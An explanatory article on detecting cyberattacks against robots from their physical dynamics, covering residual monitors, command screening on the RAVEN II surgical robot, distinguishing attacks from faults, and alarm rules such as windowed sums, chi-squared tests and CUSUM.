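# Detecting attacks on robots from physical dynamics and control invariants

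## How a robot's motion can reveal an attack

Physics-based attack detection identifies tampering with a machine by comparing how the machine moves with how it should move. It suits any system in which a computer controls a physical process. Engineers first developed it for power grids and process plants, and since the mid-2010s researchers have applied it to robots, including surgical arms, drones, ground vehicles and factory manipulators. A monitor uses a dynamics model of the robot, a set of equations that predict its next state from its current state and the commands sent to its motors. The monitor compares each prediction with the sensor readings. If the two keep differing, a reading, a command or the robot itself is not what it should be.

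An attacker who rewrites a robot's software cannot change its mass or the pull of gravity, so the relation between command and motion stays the same.

### The control loop

Nearly every robot runs on feedback. A quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, uses it to control its roll, the angle by which it leans left or right. The flight plan sets a goal, say a roll of 10 degrees. The gyroscope and other sensors measure the current angle, say 4 degrees. The controller, a short program, subtracts the current angle from the goal and gets an error of 6 degrees. It turns that error into motor commands that speed up the propellers on one side and slow down those on the other. The drone leans further, the sensors measure the new angle, the controller computes a smaller error, and the cycle repeats. On a surgical robot, each cycle must finish within a millisecond, according to Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues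 (2016), in *Safety-critical Cyber-physical Attacks*.

A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller usually computes the correction by adding three terms, based on the present error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. Fixed numbers called gains set the weight of each term and determine whether the drone settles smoothly, slowly or not at all.

### Where an attack enters the loop

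*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks on drones and rovers by whether they enter through the sensor readings, the signals to the motors, or the parameters stored in memory.

In the main example, an attacker falsifies a quadcopter's sensor readings. The quadcopter climbs to 20 metres and flies between waypoints while the attacker, who has no access to its software, uses sound from outside the aircraft to disturb the gyroscope. The reported roll angle begins to swing, and the controller corrects for swings that aren't real, tipping a drone that was flying normally. The gyroscope also misreports the resulting tilt, so the next correction is wrong too. The drone oscillates, leaves its route and crashes. A steadier falsification is less noticeable because the robot settles in the wrong place instead of oscillating. Sensor readings are falsified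 outside laboratories too. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) cites reports of false GPS signals that affected the navigation of more than 24 ships in the Black Sea.

In an attack on commands, the controller computes the right command but the motors receive a different one. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, demonstrated this on a surgical robot, where altered commands can make the arm jump by a few millimetres. If the sensors have not been tampered with, they measure the unwanted motion and the controller starts to correct it. This limits the damage from a small, constant change to the commands, which the controller's integral term gradually cancels, but it does little against a sudden large change, which moves the arm before the next correction arrives. Security researchers use the term "false data injection" for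 replacing true readings or commands with false ones chosen by the attacker.

Attacks on stored parameters are the hardest to notice. Raising a gain makes a drone overcorrect and wobble, and lowering it makes the drone respond late. Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) note in *ViSTR-GP* that changed gains or safety limits on factory arms can spoil the path and the product while the logs look normal. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, describe a worse case involving a mobile factory robot that carries loads of up to 250 kg. Its makers and installers had left default passwords in place, and researchers who got onto its internal network could replace the program in its safety controller. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw. A monitor would probably have found nothing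 odd while the robot drove down an empty corridor, because the altered program made no difference until something stood in the way.

### Why checks on messages are not enough

Encryption and authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether the values in it make physical sense. In the gyroscope attack, the reading is false before any computer can encrypt it. On the surgical robot, Lin and colleagues note that an attacker can change a command after the software checks it but before the hardware receives it. Attackers can also steal credentials. Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that reprogrammed industrial controllers, installed drivers signed with two stolen certificates, so the computers accepted them as genuine.

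Network intrusion detection systems have a different weakness. They mostly look for malformed messages, fields outside their permitted range, or signatures of known attacks, and an attacker who swaps one valid command for another triggers none of these checks. Lin and colleagues give an example from the American power grid, where changing a single bit in a message can turn a valid command to open a circuit breaker into an equally valid command to close it.

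A fixed limit on the command does not solve this either. Surgical robots already cap motor torque, but a torque below the cap can still throw the arm off course. Whether a torque is dangerous depends on the arm's position and speed, which a dynamics model, unlike a fixed limit, can take into account.

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011), written with Stuxnet in mind, makes the classic argument for monitoring physical behaviour. It argues that attackers may hide how they got in and what they changed, but to do physical damage they must at some point send readings or commands that do not fit the expected behaviour of the process. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because an attacker who controls enough of the signals can also falsify the evidence. Quinonez and colleagues explicitly exclude that case, because their defence needs at least one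 combination of sensor and motor that still reveals the anomaly.

### A cart, a model and a residual

Control engineers usually write a simple dynamics model in state-space form:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

The state x is the list of quantities that describe the robot now, u is the command, x' is the state one time step later, and y is the expected sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state evolves without a command, B describes the effect of a command, and C picks out the part of the state that the sensors measure. For a real system, both equations also include noise.

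Quinonez and colleagues illustrate the form with a vehicle that moves along a line, which can stand for a cart. The state is its position p and speed v, the command is an acceleration a, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and the only sensor measures position. Without friction or drag:

p' = p + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1a

In matrix form, A = [1 0.1; 0 1], B = [0; 0.1] and C = [1 0], where a semicolon starts a new row.

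Suppose the cart is at 2.000 m, moving at 1.00 m/s, and the controller commands a steady 0.50 m/s². The model predicts that after one step the cart will be at 2.100 m, moving at 1.05 m/s. If an attacker adds 0.30 m to every position reading, the sensor will report 2.400 m instead. The residual is the difference between the sensor's reading and the model's prediction, here 0.300 m. If nobody notices the attack, a cart heading for the 5-metre mark will stop 0.30 m short of it.

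An attack on the command leaves a different trace. Suppose the readings are honest but the motor receives 2.00 m/s² in place of 0.50, and the controller has not yet reacted:

| Time (s) | Predicted position (m) | Residual if the reading is shifted by 0.30 m | Residual if the motor receives 2.00 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.100 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 2.205 | 0.300 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 2.315 | 0.300 | 0.045 |
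| 0.4 | 2.430 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

The false command quadruples the acceleration but does not change the measured position at the first step, because acceleration has to change the speed before the speed can change the position. After one second, the residual is 0.675 m. A speed sensor would have exposed the attack one step sooner, so a monitor's performance depends on the choice of sensors as well as the quality of its equations.

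In the table, the model makes each prediction from its previous one and never uses the readings. A real monitor can't do this for long, because the prediction drifts away from the position of even a healthy cart. The cart equations treat speed as constant within each step, which leaves out 2.5 mm of travel per step at an acceleration of 0.50 m/s², and friction adds its own error. Restarting the prediction from each new reading stops the drift but also hides the attack after the first false reading. The 0.30 m shift produces a residual at that reading, but later predictions start from the falsified position and so match the false readings. Quinonez and colleagues take an approach between these two by using the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the state by combining predictions from a nonlinear model with noisy readings.

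Predictions of a robot's motion always contain some error. Quinonez and colleagues observe that if engineers could predict the motion exactly from the robot's commands, the robot would not need sensors. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the attack's effects small enough to fall within that error.

### The parts of a monitor

Every monitor of this type has four parts: a model, a residual, a decision rule and a response.

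The choice of model determines which attacks the residual can reveal. The cart model starts from the command that the controller sends to the motor. If someone alters the controller's gains, the controller sends bad commands, but the motor carries them out and the cart moves as the model predicts, so the residual stays near zero. Choi and colleagues avoid this by modelling the controller and the vehicle together. Their equations take the target as input (roll to 30 degrees, say) and predict the angle that the drone should reach under its normal gains, so a changed gain produces a mismatch. They call the result a control invariant, a relation between commands, sensor readings and motion that holds whenever the robot and its controller work normally. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes another remedy,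 which is to run a second copy of the control algorithm and compare its commands with the controller's. It also describes checking whether the predicted next state would break a safety limit, which can catch a dangerous command before it causes damage.

The decision rule determines when residuals trigger an alarm. The simplest rule raises an alarm when any single residual is too large. Other rules, such as the running sum CUSUM, add up residuals over time and compare the total with a threshold, so they also catch small errors that persist.

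The response is what the robot does after the alarm. It may stop, ignore the suspect sensor, switch to a backup controller or call a human. Research tends to focus far more on the first three parts than on the response, although detecting an attack does little to help a drone that then has no safe way to fly.

### Attack, fault or gust of wind

A large residual does not identify its cause, because a gust or a chipped propeller can push a drone away from its predicted angle just as an attack can. Gusts are easier to distinguish from attacks, since the controller usually corrects for them within moments. Choi and colleagues add up errors over a limited window and reset the sum when the window ends, which keeps brief disturbances from triggering an alarm. A fault such as a chipped propeller is harder to distinguish because it persists, as an attack does.

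In *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, Roy and Dey (2023) model both attacks and faults as an unknown push added to the state equation. If an attacker has altered the commands, the push can only point in directions the motors can produce, which are those contained in B. A physical fault pushes in its own directions, which engineers can work out beforehand by analysing how the machine fails. The method estimates the unknown push and checks which set of directions it is closer to. In a simulation with two state variables, the attack moved them in the ratio 3 to 2 and the fault in the ratio 2 to 5. The method distinguished the attack from the fault once its estimates had settled, which took about 0.2 seconds in the fault case.

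The method assumes that the sensor readings are trustworthy and that an attack and a fault never occur together. It also fails when the two sets of directions overlap, as they often will on robots. For example, a worn motor that delivers 80% of the commanded torque produces the same motion as an attack that scales every command down to 80%, so no analysis of the mechanics can tell them apart.

Telling an attack from a fault requires evidence from another source. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) place one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine. An attack on the link between them affects the two detectors differently from a fault in the machine. The researchers prove that this difference can be used to tell the two apart, but they have tested the method only in simulation.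 In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine physical measurements with computer logs in five case studies on small-scale energy systems.

Halting a factory arm after an alarm is sensible whether the cause is an attack or a fault, so the distinction may not matter much for the first second. It matters a great deal afterwards, because a technician who mistakes an attack for a fault could replace a healthy motor and leave the intruder in the network. Lin and colleagues note that surgical arms also jump suddenly in ordinary practice, through hardware failure or human error, and that the jump itself does not show where an attacker got in or which flaw needs a patch.

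### From power grids to robots

The mathematics used to detect attacks was first used to find broken equipment. By 2016, according to Urbina and colleagues, engineers had been finding faults by comparing sensor readings with model predictions for more than four decades. They designed those systems for random failures and accidents, but an attacker can study the detector and choose signals that get past it.

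The first clear warnings came from research on power grids. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that false data injection can get past the checks grid operators use to reject bad measurements. It also credits Mo and Sinopoli with showing that an attacker can defeat residual detectors by replaying old readings. Cárdenas and colleagues then tested detection and automatic response on a model of a chemical reactor.

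By the mid-2010s, the work was scattered across control theory, computer security and power engineering, each with its own models, metrics and test set-ups. Urbina and colleagues brought it into a single scheme in their 2016 report for NIST, the US standards agency. Two years later, the same nine researchers published a journal survey, *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018). The surgical robot study dates from 2016, and the drone and rover monitors of Choi and Quinonez followed in 2018 and 2020. Akowuah and Kong (2021) thought road vehicles needed their own survey, *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*. One of their examples is a car that rolls downhill while its attacked GPS receiver indicates that it is standing still.

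The problem is harder for robots than for plants. A grid operator has hundreds of milliseconds or more to deliver a command, while the surgical robot has one millisecond for a whole control cycle, and a moving arm or drone follows nonlinear equations that are harder to fit. Cárdenas and colleagues expected the method to raise a negligible number of false alarms for certain control systems, but Aftabi and colleagues, writing about industrial arms fourteen years later, say that physics-based detectors raise false alarms frequently and struggle when many joints move at once. Legged robots are harder still, because the forces on the body change whenever a foot lands or lifts. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists a detector that accounts for ground contact and gait phase among the defences that researchers have yet to build.

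## Screening commands before a surgical robot executes them

In the cart example, a false motor command did not show up in the position readings until the cart had moved. On a surgical robot that is too late, because an instrument inside a patient can tear tissue within milliseconds. Command screening therefore checks each command before it reaches the motors. A dynamics model predicts what the command would do to the robot, and the screen blocks the command if the predicted effect is unsafe.

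Alemzadeh and colleagues studied attacks on the RAVEN II, an open research robot for keyhole surgery, and built a defense that screens commands before the robot executes them.

### The gap between checking and use

The surgeon works at a console, which sends the desired position and orientation of each instrument over a network to the robot's control computer. Software there works out the joint positions this requires, and a PID controller calculates the torque each motor needs. An interface board converts the torque values into electrical signals for the motors, which pull on the joints through cables. Encoders measure how far each motor has turned, and the software uses their readings to estimate where the joints are.

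The RAVEN II already had several safeguards. Lifting a foot from the pedal engages the brakes, and pressing a button stops the robot at any time. The software also compares every motor command with a fixed limit and checks that the desired joint positions lie inside the robot's workspace. If a command fails a check, the software stops sending a regular "I'm alive" signal to a separate safety processor, which then halts the robot.

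The software runs these checks as its last step before sending the command. The interface board does not check the command again, so an attacker with access to the control computer can change it after it passes them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Stricter limits in these checks would not close the gap, because the motors would still receive an unchecked value.

The attacker needs access to the hospital network and then to the control computer, where an ordinary user account is enough. Alemzadeh and colleagues consider this realistic, and cite a hospital where intruders had entered the network through a blood gas analyser. On the physical robot, altered commands made the arm jump and triggered an emergency stop, and in a few cases the jump broke the arm's cables. In simulation, the controller corrected small torque errors unless the errors lasted longer than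 64 milliseconds.

### Predicting the next millisecond

The screen intercepts each torque command on its way to the motors and works out how the arm would respond. For a robot arm, the equations of motion usually have this form:

M(q)a + C(q, v) + G(q) + F(v) = τ

Here q stands for the joint positions, v for their velocities and a for their accelerations. M(q) is the arm's inertia, which depends on its pose. C covers the forces that moving joints exert on one another, G is gravity, F is friction and τ is the torque on the joints. Everything in the equation except a is known, so the screen can solve for a.

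Alemzadeh and colleagues use one set of equations for the joints and another for the motors. They took masses and inertias from the robot's design files and tuned the remaining coefficients by hand until the model's path lay close to the robot's. A simple numerical recipe, Euler's method, then moves the state forward by one step of h = 0.001 seconds:

v' = v + ha

q' = q + hv

The predicted joint motion determines how far the tool tip would move. The command should not reach the motors if the tip would jump more than 1 mm within 1–2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from expert surgeons. The robot can instead hold its last safe position or go into an emergency stop.

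As with the cart, a harmful torque changes the predicted velocity one step before it changes the predicted position, which is presumably why the screen's alerts are based on velocities and accelerations.

The arm's speed affects the result. If a command would accelerate the tip at 100 m/s² from rest, the tip would move 0.2 mm in 2 milliseconds, well within the limit. If the tip were already moving at 0.45 m/s in the same direction, it would move 1.1 mm in that time, and the screen should block the command.

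The model covers only three of the arm's seven degrees of freedom (independent ways to move): the shoulder, the elbow and the joint that slides the instrument in and out. These largely determine where the instrument's tip is, while the other four mainly turn the instrument or work its jaws. Leaving out those four saves computing time, but the screening would miss a command that suddenly twisted the instrument or opened its jaws.

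Prediction with Euler's method took 0.011 milliseconds on average, about 1% of the robot's 1-millisecond control cycle. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a more complex method, took 0.032 milliseconds, which also fits within the cycle, but it was no more accurate overall. Its average errors were 0.9° and 1.8° in the rotating joints and 1.4 mm in the sliding joint, compared with 1.0°, 1.4° and 1.3 mm for Euler's method. These times are averages, and a robot has to meet its deadline even in the slowest cycle.

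The model may be accurate enough to catch jumps of 1 mm even though its error is 1.3 mm. The researchers measured that error over whole trajectories, while the screen needs only the change over the next step or two, where the error is probably far smaller.

### Thresholds and the three-signal rule

Alemzadeh and colleagues ran the model 600 times without faults, along two trajectories, to find out how fast the arm normally moves. They set the threshold for each signal between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentile of the recorded values, so one or two in every thousand values from normal motion exceed it. Using the highest recorded value instead would have let a single outlier set the threshold.

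One such threshold would raise too many false alarms on its own. If the percentiles refer to individual milliseconds, normal motion would cross it once or twice every second. The screen therefore raises an alert only when motor acceleration, motor velocity and joint velocity all exceed their thresholds at the same time, so an error in one estimate cannot stop the operation.

If the three signals were independent, the probability of all three crossing their thresholds in the same millisecond would be at most 0.002³, or 8 in a billion, which is at most about one false alarm every 35 hours of operation. But the signals are not independent, because cables connect the joints to the motors and a quick hand movement by the surgeon raises all three at once. False alarms are therefore probably much more frequent. Two trajectories are also a narrow sample of how surgeons move.

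### What the simulated attacks showed

The study tested two scenarios. In one, the attacker alters the surgeon's input after the software has received it, so the robot moves toward a false target. In the other, the attacker alters the motor torque after the software has checked it. Each case is one simulated run with an alteration of a particular size and duration, and the researchers repeated every setting at least 20 times.

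| | Altered surgeon input (1,925 runs) | Altered motor torque (1,361 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives, predictive screen | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| True positives, built-in checks | 53.3% | 81.0% |
| False positives, predictive screen | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| False positives, built-in checks | 7.7% | 4.6% |

The predictive screen caught jumps that the built-in checks missed, 152 in the first scenario and 84 in the second. The built-in checks caught 13 that the screen missed, all in the first scenario.

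The built-in checks did better against altered torques, even though they never examine them, probably because they react to the consequences. Once the arm has jumped, the controller calculates a large correction, which exceeds the limit. Alemzadeh and colleagues confirm that the built-in checks respond only after the physical effect has appeared. The 81.0% detection rate therefore overstates the protection these checks give, since the jump has already affected the patient by the time they respond.

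The published rates imply that the tip jumped in about 380 of the 1,925 runs in the first scenario and 446 of the 1,361 in the second. In the other runs, the attacker changed something but the arm did not jump, often because the controller compensated for the error. A false positive appears to be an alarm in one of these other runs. If so, the screen raised about 190 false alarms in the first scenario (36% of its alarms) and about 110 in the second (20%).

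Whether these alarms were mistakes depends on the screen's purpose. A surgeon would consider them needless interruptions, but a security team would want to know that someone was altering commands. Neither could use these rates to calculate how often the screen would interrupt an ordinary operation, which matters more in practice because attacks are rare.

All the detection rates come from simulation. The researchers repeated representative attacks on the physical robot, mainly to confirm that it behaved like the model. The simulated arm apparently moved according to the same equations the screen used for its predictions. A real arm has cables that stretch and parts that wear, so the screen would probably do somewhat worse on it.

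Such a screen can be useful even if nobody attacks the robot. In *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2017) cite an average of 83.4 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 robotic procedures in the United States, often after accidental malfunctions. They note that a jump can develop within a couple of milliseconds, too fast for a person to respond. Their training simulator runs a model alongside the real robot and pushes back on the surgeon's hand when the two diverge. This feedback can help against slower errors.

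### False readings and slower errors

The screen assumes that the encoder readings are correct. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, point out that it therefore misses tampering on the return path, which carries readings from the arm back to the controller. This matters most for autonomous robots, whose controllers would move the instrument in response to false readings with no surgeon watching.

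Zhang and colleagues' own monitor checks each joint after it moves, comparing its reported motion with the torque on its motor, and its reported position with the position the controller requested. They added artificial tampering at three points to recordings of a real RAVEN II in normal operation, then measured the smallest tool-tip deviation that each comparison could detect. They regard 1 mm as the largest clinically acceptable deviation.

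| What the attacker alters | More sensitive comparison | Smallest deviation revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | Requested and reported position | 0.53 mm |
| Reported joint position | Torque and reported motion | 0.81 mm |
| Desired position | Requested and reported position | 2.85 mm |

A false desired position is the hardest to detect because the controller tracks it as accurately as a true one. After a brief lag, the requested and reported positions agree again. Better controllers track more closely, which makes this attack harder to detect.

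These figures are optimistic. "Revealed" means that a tampered stretch of recording scored higher than a clean one 90% of the time, which is easier than raising an alarm at the right moment. A monitor that scores 227-millisecond windows makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so wrongly flagging 1% of the windows would produce almost 160 false alarms an hour. Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect false readings, but when they fixed an acceptable alarm rate, they found no size of tampering at which it worked. The 0.53 mm figure also depends on the assumption that the controller does not correct the false torque, although the controller often did so in the 2016 simulations.

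The recordings also show that the 1 mm rule can miss small false steps. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the arm's joints take 9 to 26 milliseconds to complete 90% of a sudden commanded step. At that rate, a false step of 20 mm would move the tip by an average of at least 1.4 mm every 2 milliseconds, enough to trigger the rule. A false step of 2 mm would move the tip by an average of at most 0.4 mm in that time and would not trigger the rule, although the step is twice the deviation they consider acceptable.

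### Fixed limits and prediction

Fixed limits need no dynamics model, and they can be stricter about slow errors than a rule against sudden jumps. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes a robot that removes part of a kidney under human supervision. Its controller caps the instrument's speed at 2 mm/s while it cuts or moves inside tissue, 5 mm/s close to tissue and 60 mm/s in free space. At 2 mm/s, the instrument takes 3 seconds to cross a 6 mm safety margin, which gives the supervisor time to stop it.

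A jump of 1 mm in 2 milliseconds is a speed of 500 mm/s, or 250 times the kidney robot's cutting speed. An instrument drifting towards an artery at 20 mm/s would pass the RAVEN II's jump rule but break the kidney robot's speed limit. But the kidney robot's controller applies its limits to commanded motion, so they would not help if an attacker altered the command after that point.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
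|---|---|---|
| Torque limit | Commands above the motor's cap | Harmful commands below the cap |
| Joint or workspace limit | Positions outside the permitted region | Wrong movements inside it |
| Speed limit | Fast movement, including some that never becomes a jump | Slow movement to the wrong place |
| Prediction of jumps | Sudden movement from a torque below the cap | Slow drift, false sensor readings |
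| Prediction with no-go zones | Movement towards a mapped danger | Harm outside the mapped zones, false position readings |

The no-go zones in the last row combine a workspace limit with a prediction. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, developed such a screen for surgical robots that follow a learned policy, a neural network that turns observations into commands. They surround a delicate structure with a simple shape such as a sphere and define a quantity b, the squared distance from the sphere's centre to the instrument minus the squared radius. It is positive outside the sphere and zero at the surface. The screen accepts a command only if, according to the model,

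rate of change of b ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive constant. The instrument may approach the sphere, but the permitted speed shrinks as it gets closer. With a radius of 10 mm and γ = 5 per second, an instrument 20 mm from the centre may approach at up to 37.5 mm/s. At 12 mm from the centre the limit is about 9 mm/s, and at the surface it is zero. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the screen replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it, so the robot can often go around the obstacle and continue.

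The predictions come from a dynamics model learned from 100 demonstrations per task. Since the model is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, Hu and colleagues add a margin for its measured error and keep the robot close to states seen in the demonstrations. They tested the method in simulation and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a commercial surgical robot. In the tightest simulated tasks, such as picking up a needle, policies often hit the no-go zone in every run without the screen. Adding the screen reduced violations almost to zero.

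The screen protects against a policy's mistakes and was not designed to stop attackers. It also depends on an accurate reading of the instrument's position. Zhang and colleagues found that, even without tampering, the reported position of one RAVEN II joint drifted 0.8° from its true position over six hours under a 500 g load, because the cables stretch. If the ratio of degrees to millimetres in their other results applies here, the tip would be about 6 mm from its reported position. That error would barely affect a prediction of the next millisecond's jump, but it could put a no-go zone in the wrong place.

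### Monitors that recognise the surgical step

The kidney robot can change its speed limit from one phase to the next because its own software plans the operation. On a teleoperated robot, the surgeon decides what to do next, and a monitor has to infer that decision from the motion. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019), an early attempt, gave each step of a practice task, removing damaged tissue, its own safety limits. The study included only a few trials, with operators who were not experts.

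Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) replaced such limits with neural networks in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*. One network identifies the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue or pulling the thread. A second network, trained for that gesture, classifies the motion as normal or abnormal. The gesture matters because opening the jaws is correct when the instrument holds a block over its container but an error while it is carrying the block there. A model of the arm's mechanics would predict both movements equally well, so it would not flag the error.

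For the block task, they used a simulated RAVEN II and altered the jaw angle and instrument position in 651 experiments. In 498 of these, the robot dropped the block or failed to release it. For suturing, they used 39 recorded demonstrations from the da Vinci Research Kit and labelled 144 of the 793 gestures as errors. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

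| | F1 with gesture | F1 without gesture | Average timing with gesture | Average timing without gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block task | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1,693 ms late | 457 ms late |
| Suturing | 0.76 | 0.72 | 57 ms late | 221 ms early |

Knowing the gesture improved detection but delayed it, since the monitor must recognise the gesture before it can assess the motion. Detection timing also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than five seconds in the block task. The computation alone took 2 to 3 milliseconds, longer than a RAVEN II control cycle. These monitors can warn a surgeon about a developing error, but they cannot replace a screen that has to block a jump before the robot executes it.

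False alarms were also common. Even when Yasar and Alemzadeh tested the error detectors separately and supplied the correct gesture boundaries, the best version for suturing flagged about 27% of normal motion samples as errors.

Later work from the same group shifted further from attacks to human error. *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh, 2022) compared networks that used information about the gesture, the task or both. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) added video and short written descriptions of gestures and typical mistakes. On recordings of practice tasks, the new system reached an F1 score of 0.760, against 0.700 for the 2022 network, which used only motion data. Without motion data, the new system still scored 0.745.

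Video could also help against attackers, because falsifying joint readings does not by itself change the camera image. Roodabeh and colleagues did not test this. Their system processes a window in about 36 milliseconds, but each window covers 2 seconds and a new window starts only every 1.2 seconds, so an error can be over before the system evaluates it. On video from real operations, it reached an F1 score of 0.746 and misclassified about 38% of the windows. That may be accurate enough to prompt a surgeon to check, but not to block a command automatically.

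## Deciding when a mismatch is an alarm

Even a healthy robot produces residuals all the time, and a decision rule that is too strict will keep interrupting it with false alarms. A laxer rule raises fewer false alarms but can miss more attacks. No threshold avoids both problems completely, so engineers have to decide how many false alarms they can accept.

### Why one large residual is not enough

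Suppose a monitor checks one sensor every millisecond and compares each residual with a limit. In normal operation, the residuals follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A 3σ limit flags 0.27% of normal residuals, or nearly three false alarms a second. A 5σ limit cuts this to about one every half hour.

But the higher limit makes small attacks hard to detect. If an attack shifts every residual by σ, the monitor raises an alarm only when noise adds another 4σ, which takes about 30 seconds on average. Averaging the residuals reveals the shift much sooner. The average of 100 residuals has a tenth of the noise of a single one, so within a tenth of a second the shift is ten times as large as the remaining noise.

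Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), call a test "stateless" if it checks each residual on its own and "stateful" if it accumulates residuals over time. They compared the two on a room-sized water treatment plant, with each set to a false-alarm probability of 1% (presumably per sample). Both tests caught falsified acidity readings, but only the stateful test caught an attack that kept an acid pump running while reporting to the controller that it was off. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had used stateless tests.

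As a compromise, some robots test each residual separately but wait for several failures before raising an alarm. PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, ignores a sensor reading whose residual exceeds an allowed size. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), it treats a long series of ignored readings as a sign of false signals or a faulty sensor.

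*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only after two tests in a row fail, or three of the last six. If 1% of normal samples fail independently, two failures in a row occur about once in 10,000 samples. The monitor took an average of 0.35 seconds to detect attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds to detect attacks on motors. The first failure usually came one control cycle after the attack began, so most of the delay came from waiting for further failures.

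### Adding up residuals over a fixed window

A window rule adds up the sizes of the last L residuals and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ:

W(k) = |r(k − L + 1)| + … + |r(k)|

r(k) is the residual at sample k, and the vertical bars take its absolute value. A sliding window drops the oldest residual each time a new one arrives. A resetting window, like the one Choi and colleagues use, starts again from zero.

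Resetting the total after each window removes the effect of a brief gust, but it also discards evidence of an attack. Suppose a robot's residuals are normally about 0.3, and the detector uses a window of four samples with a threshold of 5. An attack that raises every residual to 1.0, more than three times its normal size, brings each window's total to only 4.0, so it can continue indefinitely without an alarm.

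Stronger attacks can also escape detection if a reset splits them across two windows. Four residuals of 1.5 add up to 6.0, which is enough for an alarm if they fall within one window. If the reset comes halfway through, each window contains two of them and two normal residuals, and each total is only 3.6. A sliding window would catch this attack, but it would still miss the endless residuals of 1.0, because any four of them add up to only 4.0.

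A longer window can detect weaker attacks, because the contribution of a persistent shift to the total grows in proportion to the number of samples, while random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. However, a longer window also slows the response. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) reports this trade-off for a ground vehicle, where short windows allowed faster detection and long ones revealed more hidden attacks.

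### The chi-squared test

A residual of 0.3 means little without knowing how large residuals normally are. It also matters whether the residuals of different sensors usually rise and fall together. A Kalman filter supplies both pieces of information, because it calculates the uncertainty of its own predictions. If P describes the uncertainty of the estimated state and R the sensor noise, the residuals have the covariance matrix

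Σ = CPCᵀ + R

where C is the matrix from the cart example that picks out the measured quantities. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each residual, and the other entries describe how pairs of residuals vary together. The chi-squared test combines all the residuals of one sample into a single score:

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

With one sensor, z is the squared residual divided by its variance. If the cart's position residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the false shift of 0.30 m gives z = 9.

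With two sensors, the score z also depends on how the two residuals relate to each other. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually move together. Then z is 2.5 when both are +1.5, but 22.5 when one is +1.5 and the other is −1.5. A separate limit for each sensor would treat the two cases alike, although the second almost never happens in normal operation.

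If the noise is Gaussian and the filter describes it correctly, z follows a chi-squared distribution with mean m, the number of readings. Engineers can then look up the threshold for any false-alarm probability. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows that this threshold does not depend on the particular robot, because Σ already accounts for the robot's noise. For a false-alarm probability of 1% per sample, the threshold is 6.63 with one reading and 9.21 with two.

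The test can also add up z over a window of ℓ samples and compare the total with the threshold for mℓ readings, as in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017). *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos, 2026) applies this test to a simulated arm with six joints, using a window of 100 samples. The total averages 600 in normal operation, and the threshold is 779.28, which gives a false-alarm probability of one in a million per sample. An attack therefore triggers an alarm if it raises the average z over the window from 6 to about 7.8. With the same false-alarm probability, a test on single samples would trigger only if z reached about 38.

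### CUSUM

CUSUM has no fixed window. It keeps a running sum S and subtracts an allowance b at every step:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero. Residuals smaller than b lower S, and larger ones raise it. The "max" keeps S from falling below zero during a long quiet period, which would hide a later attack.

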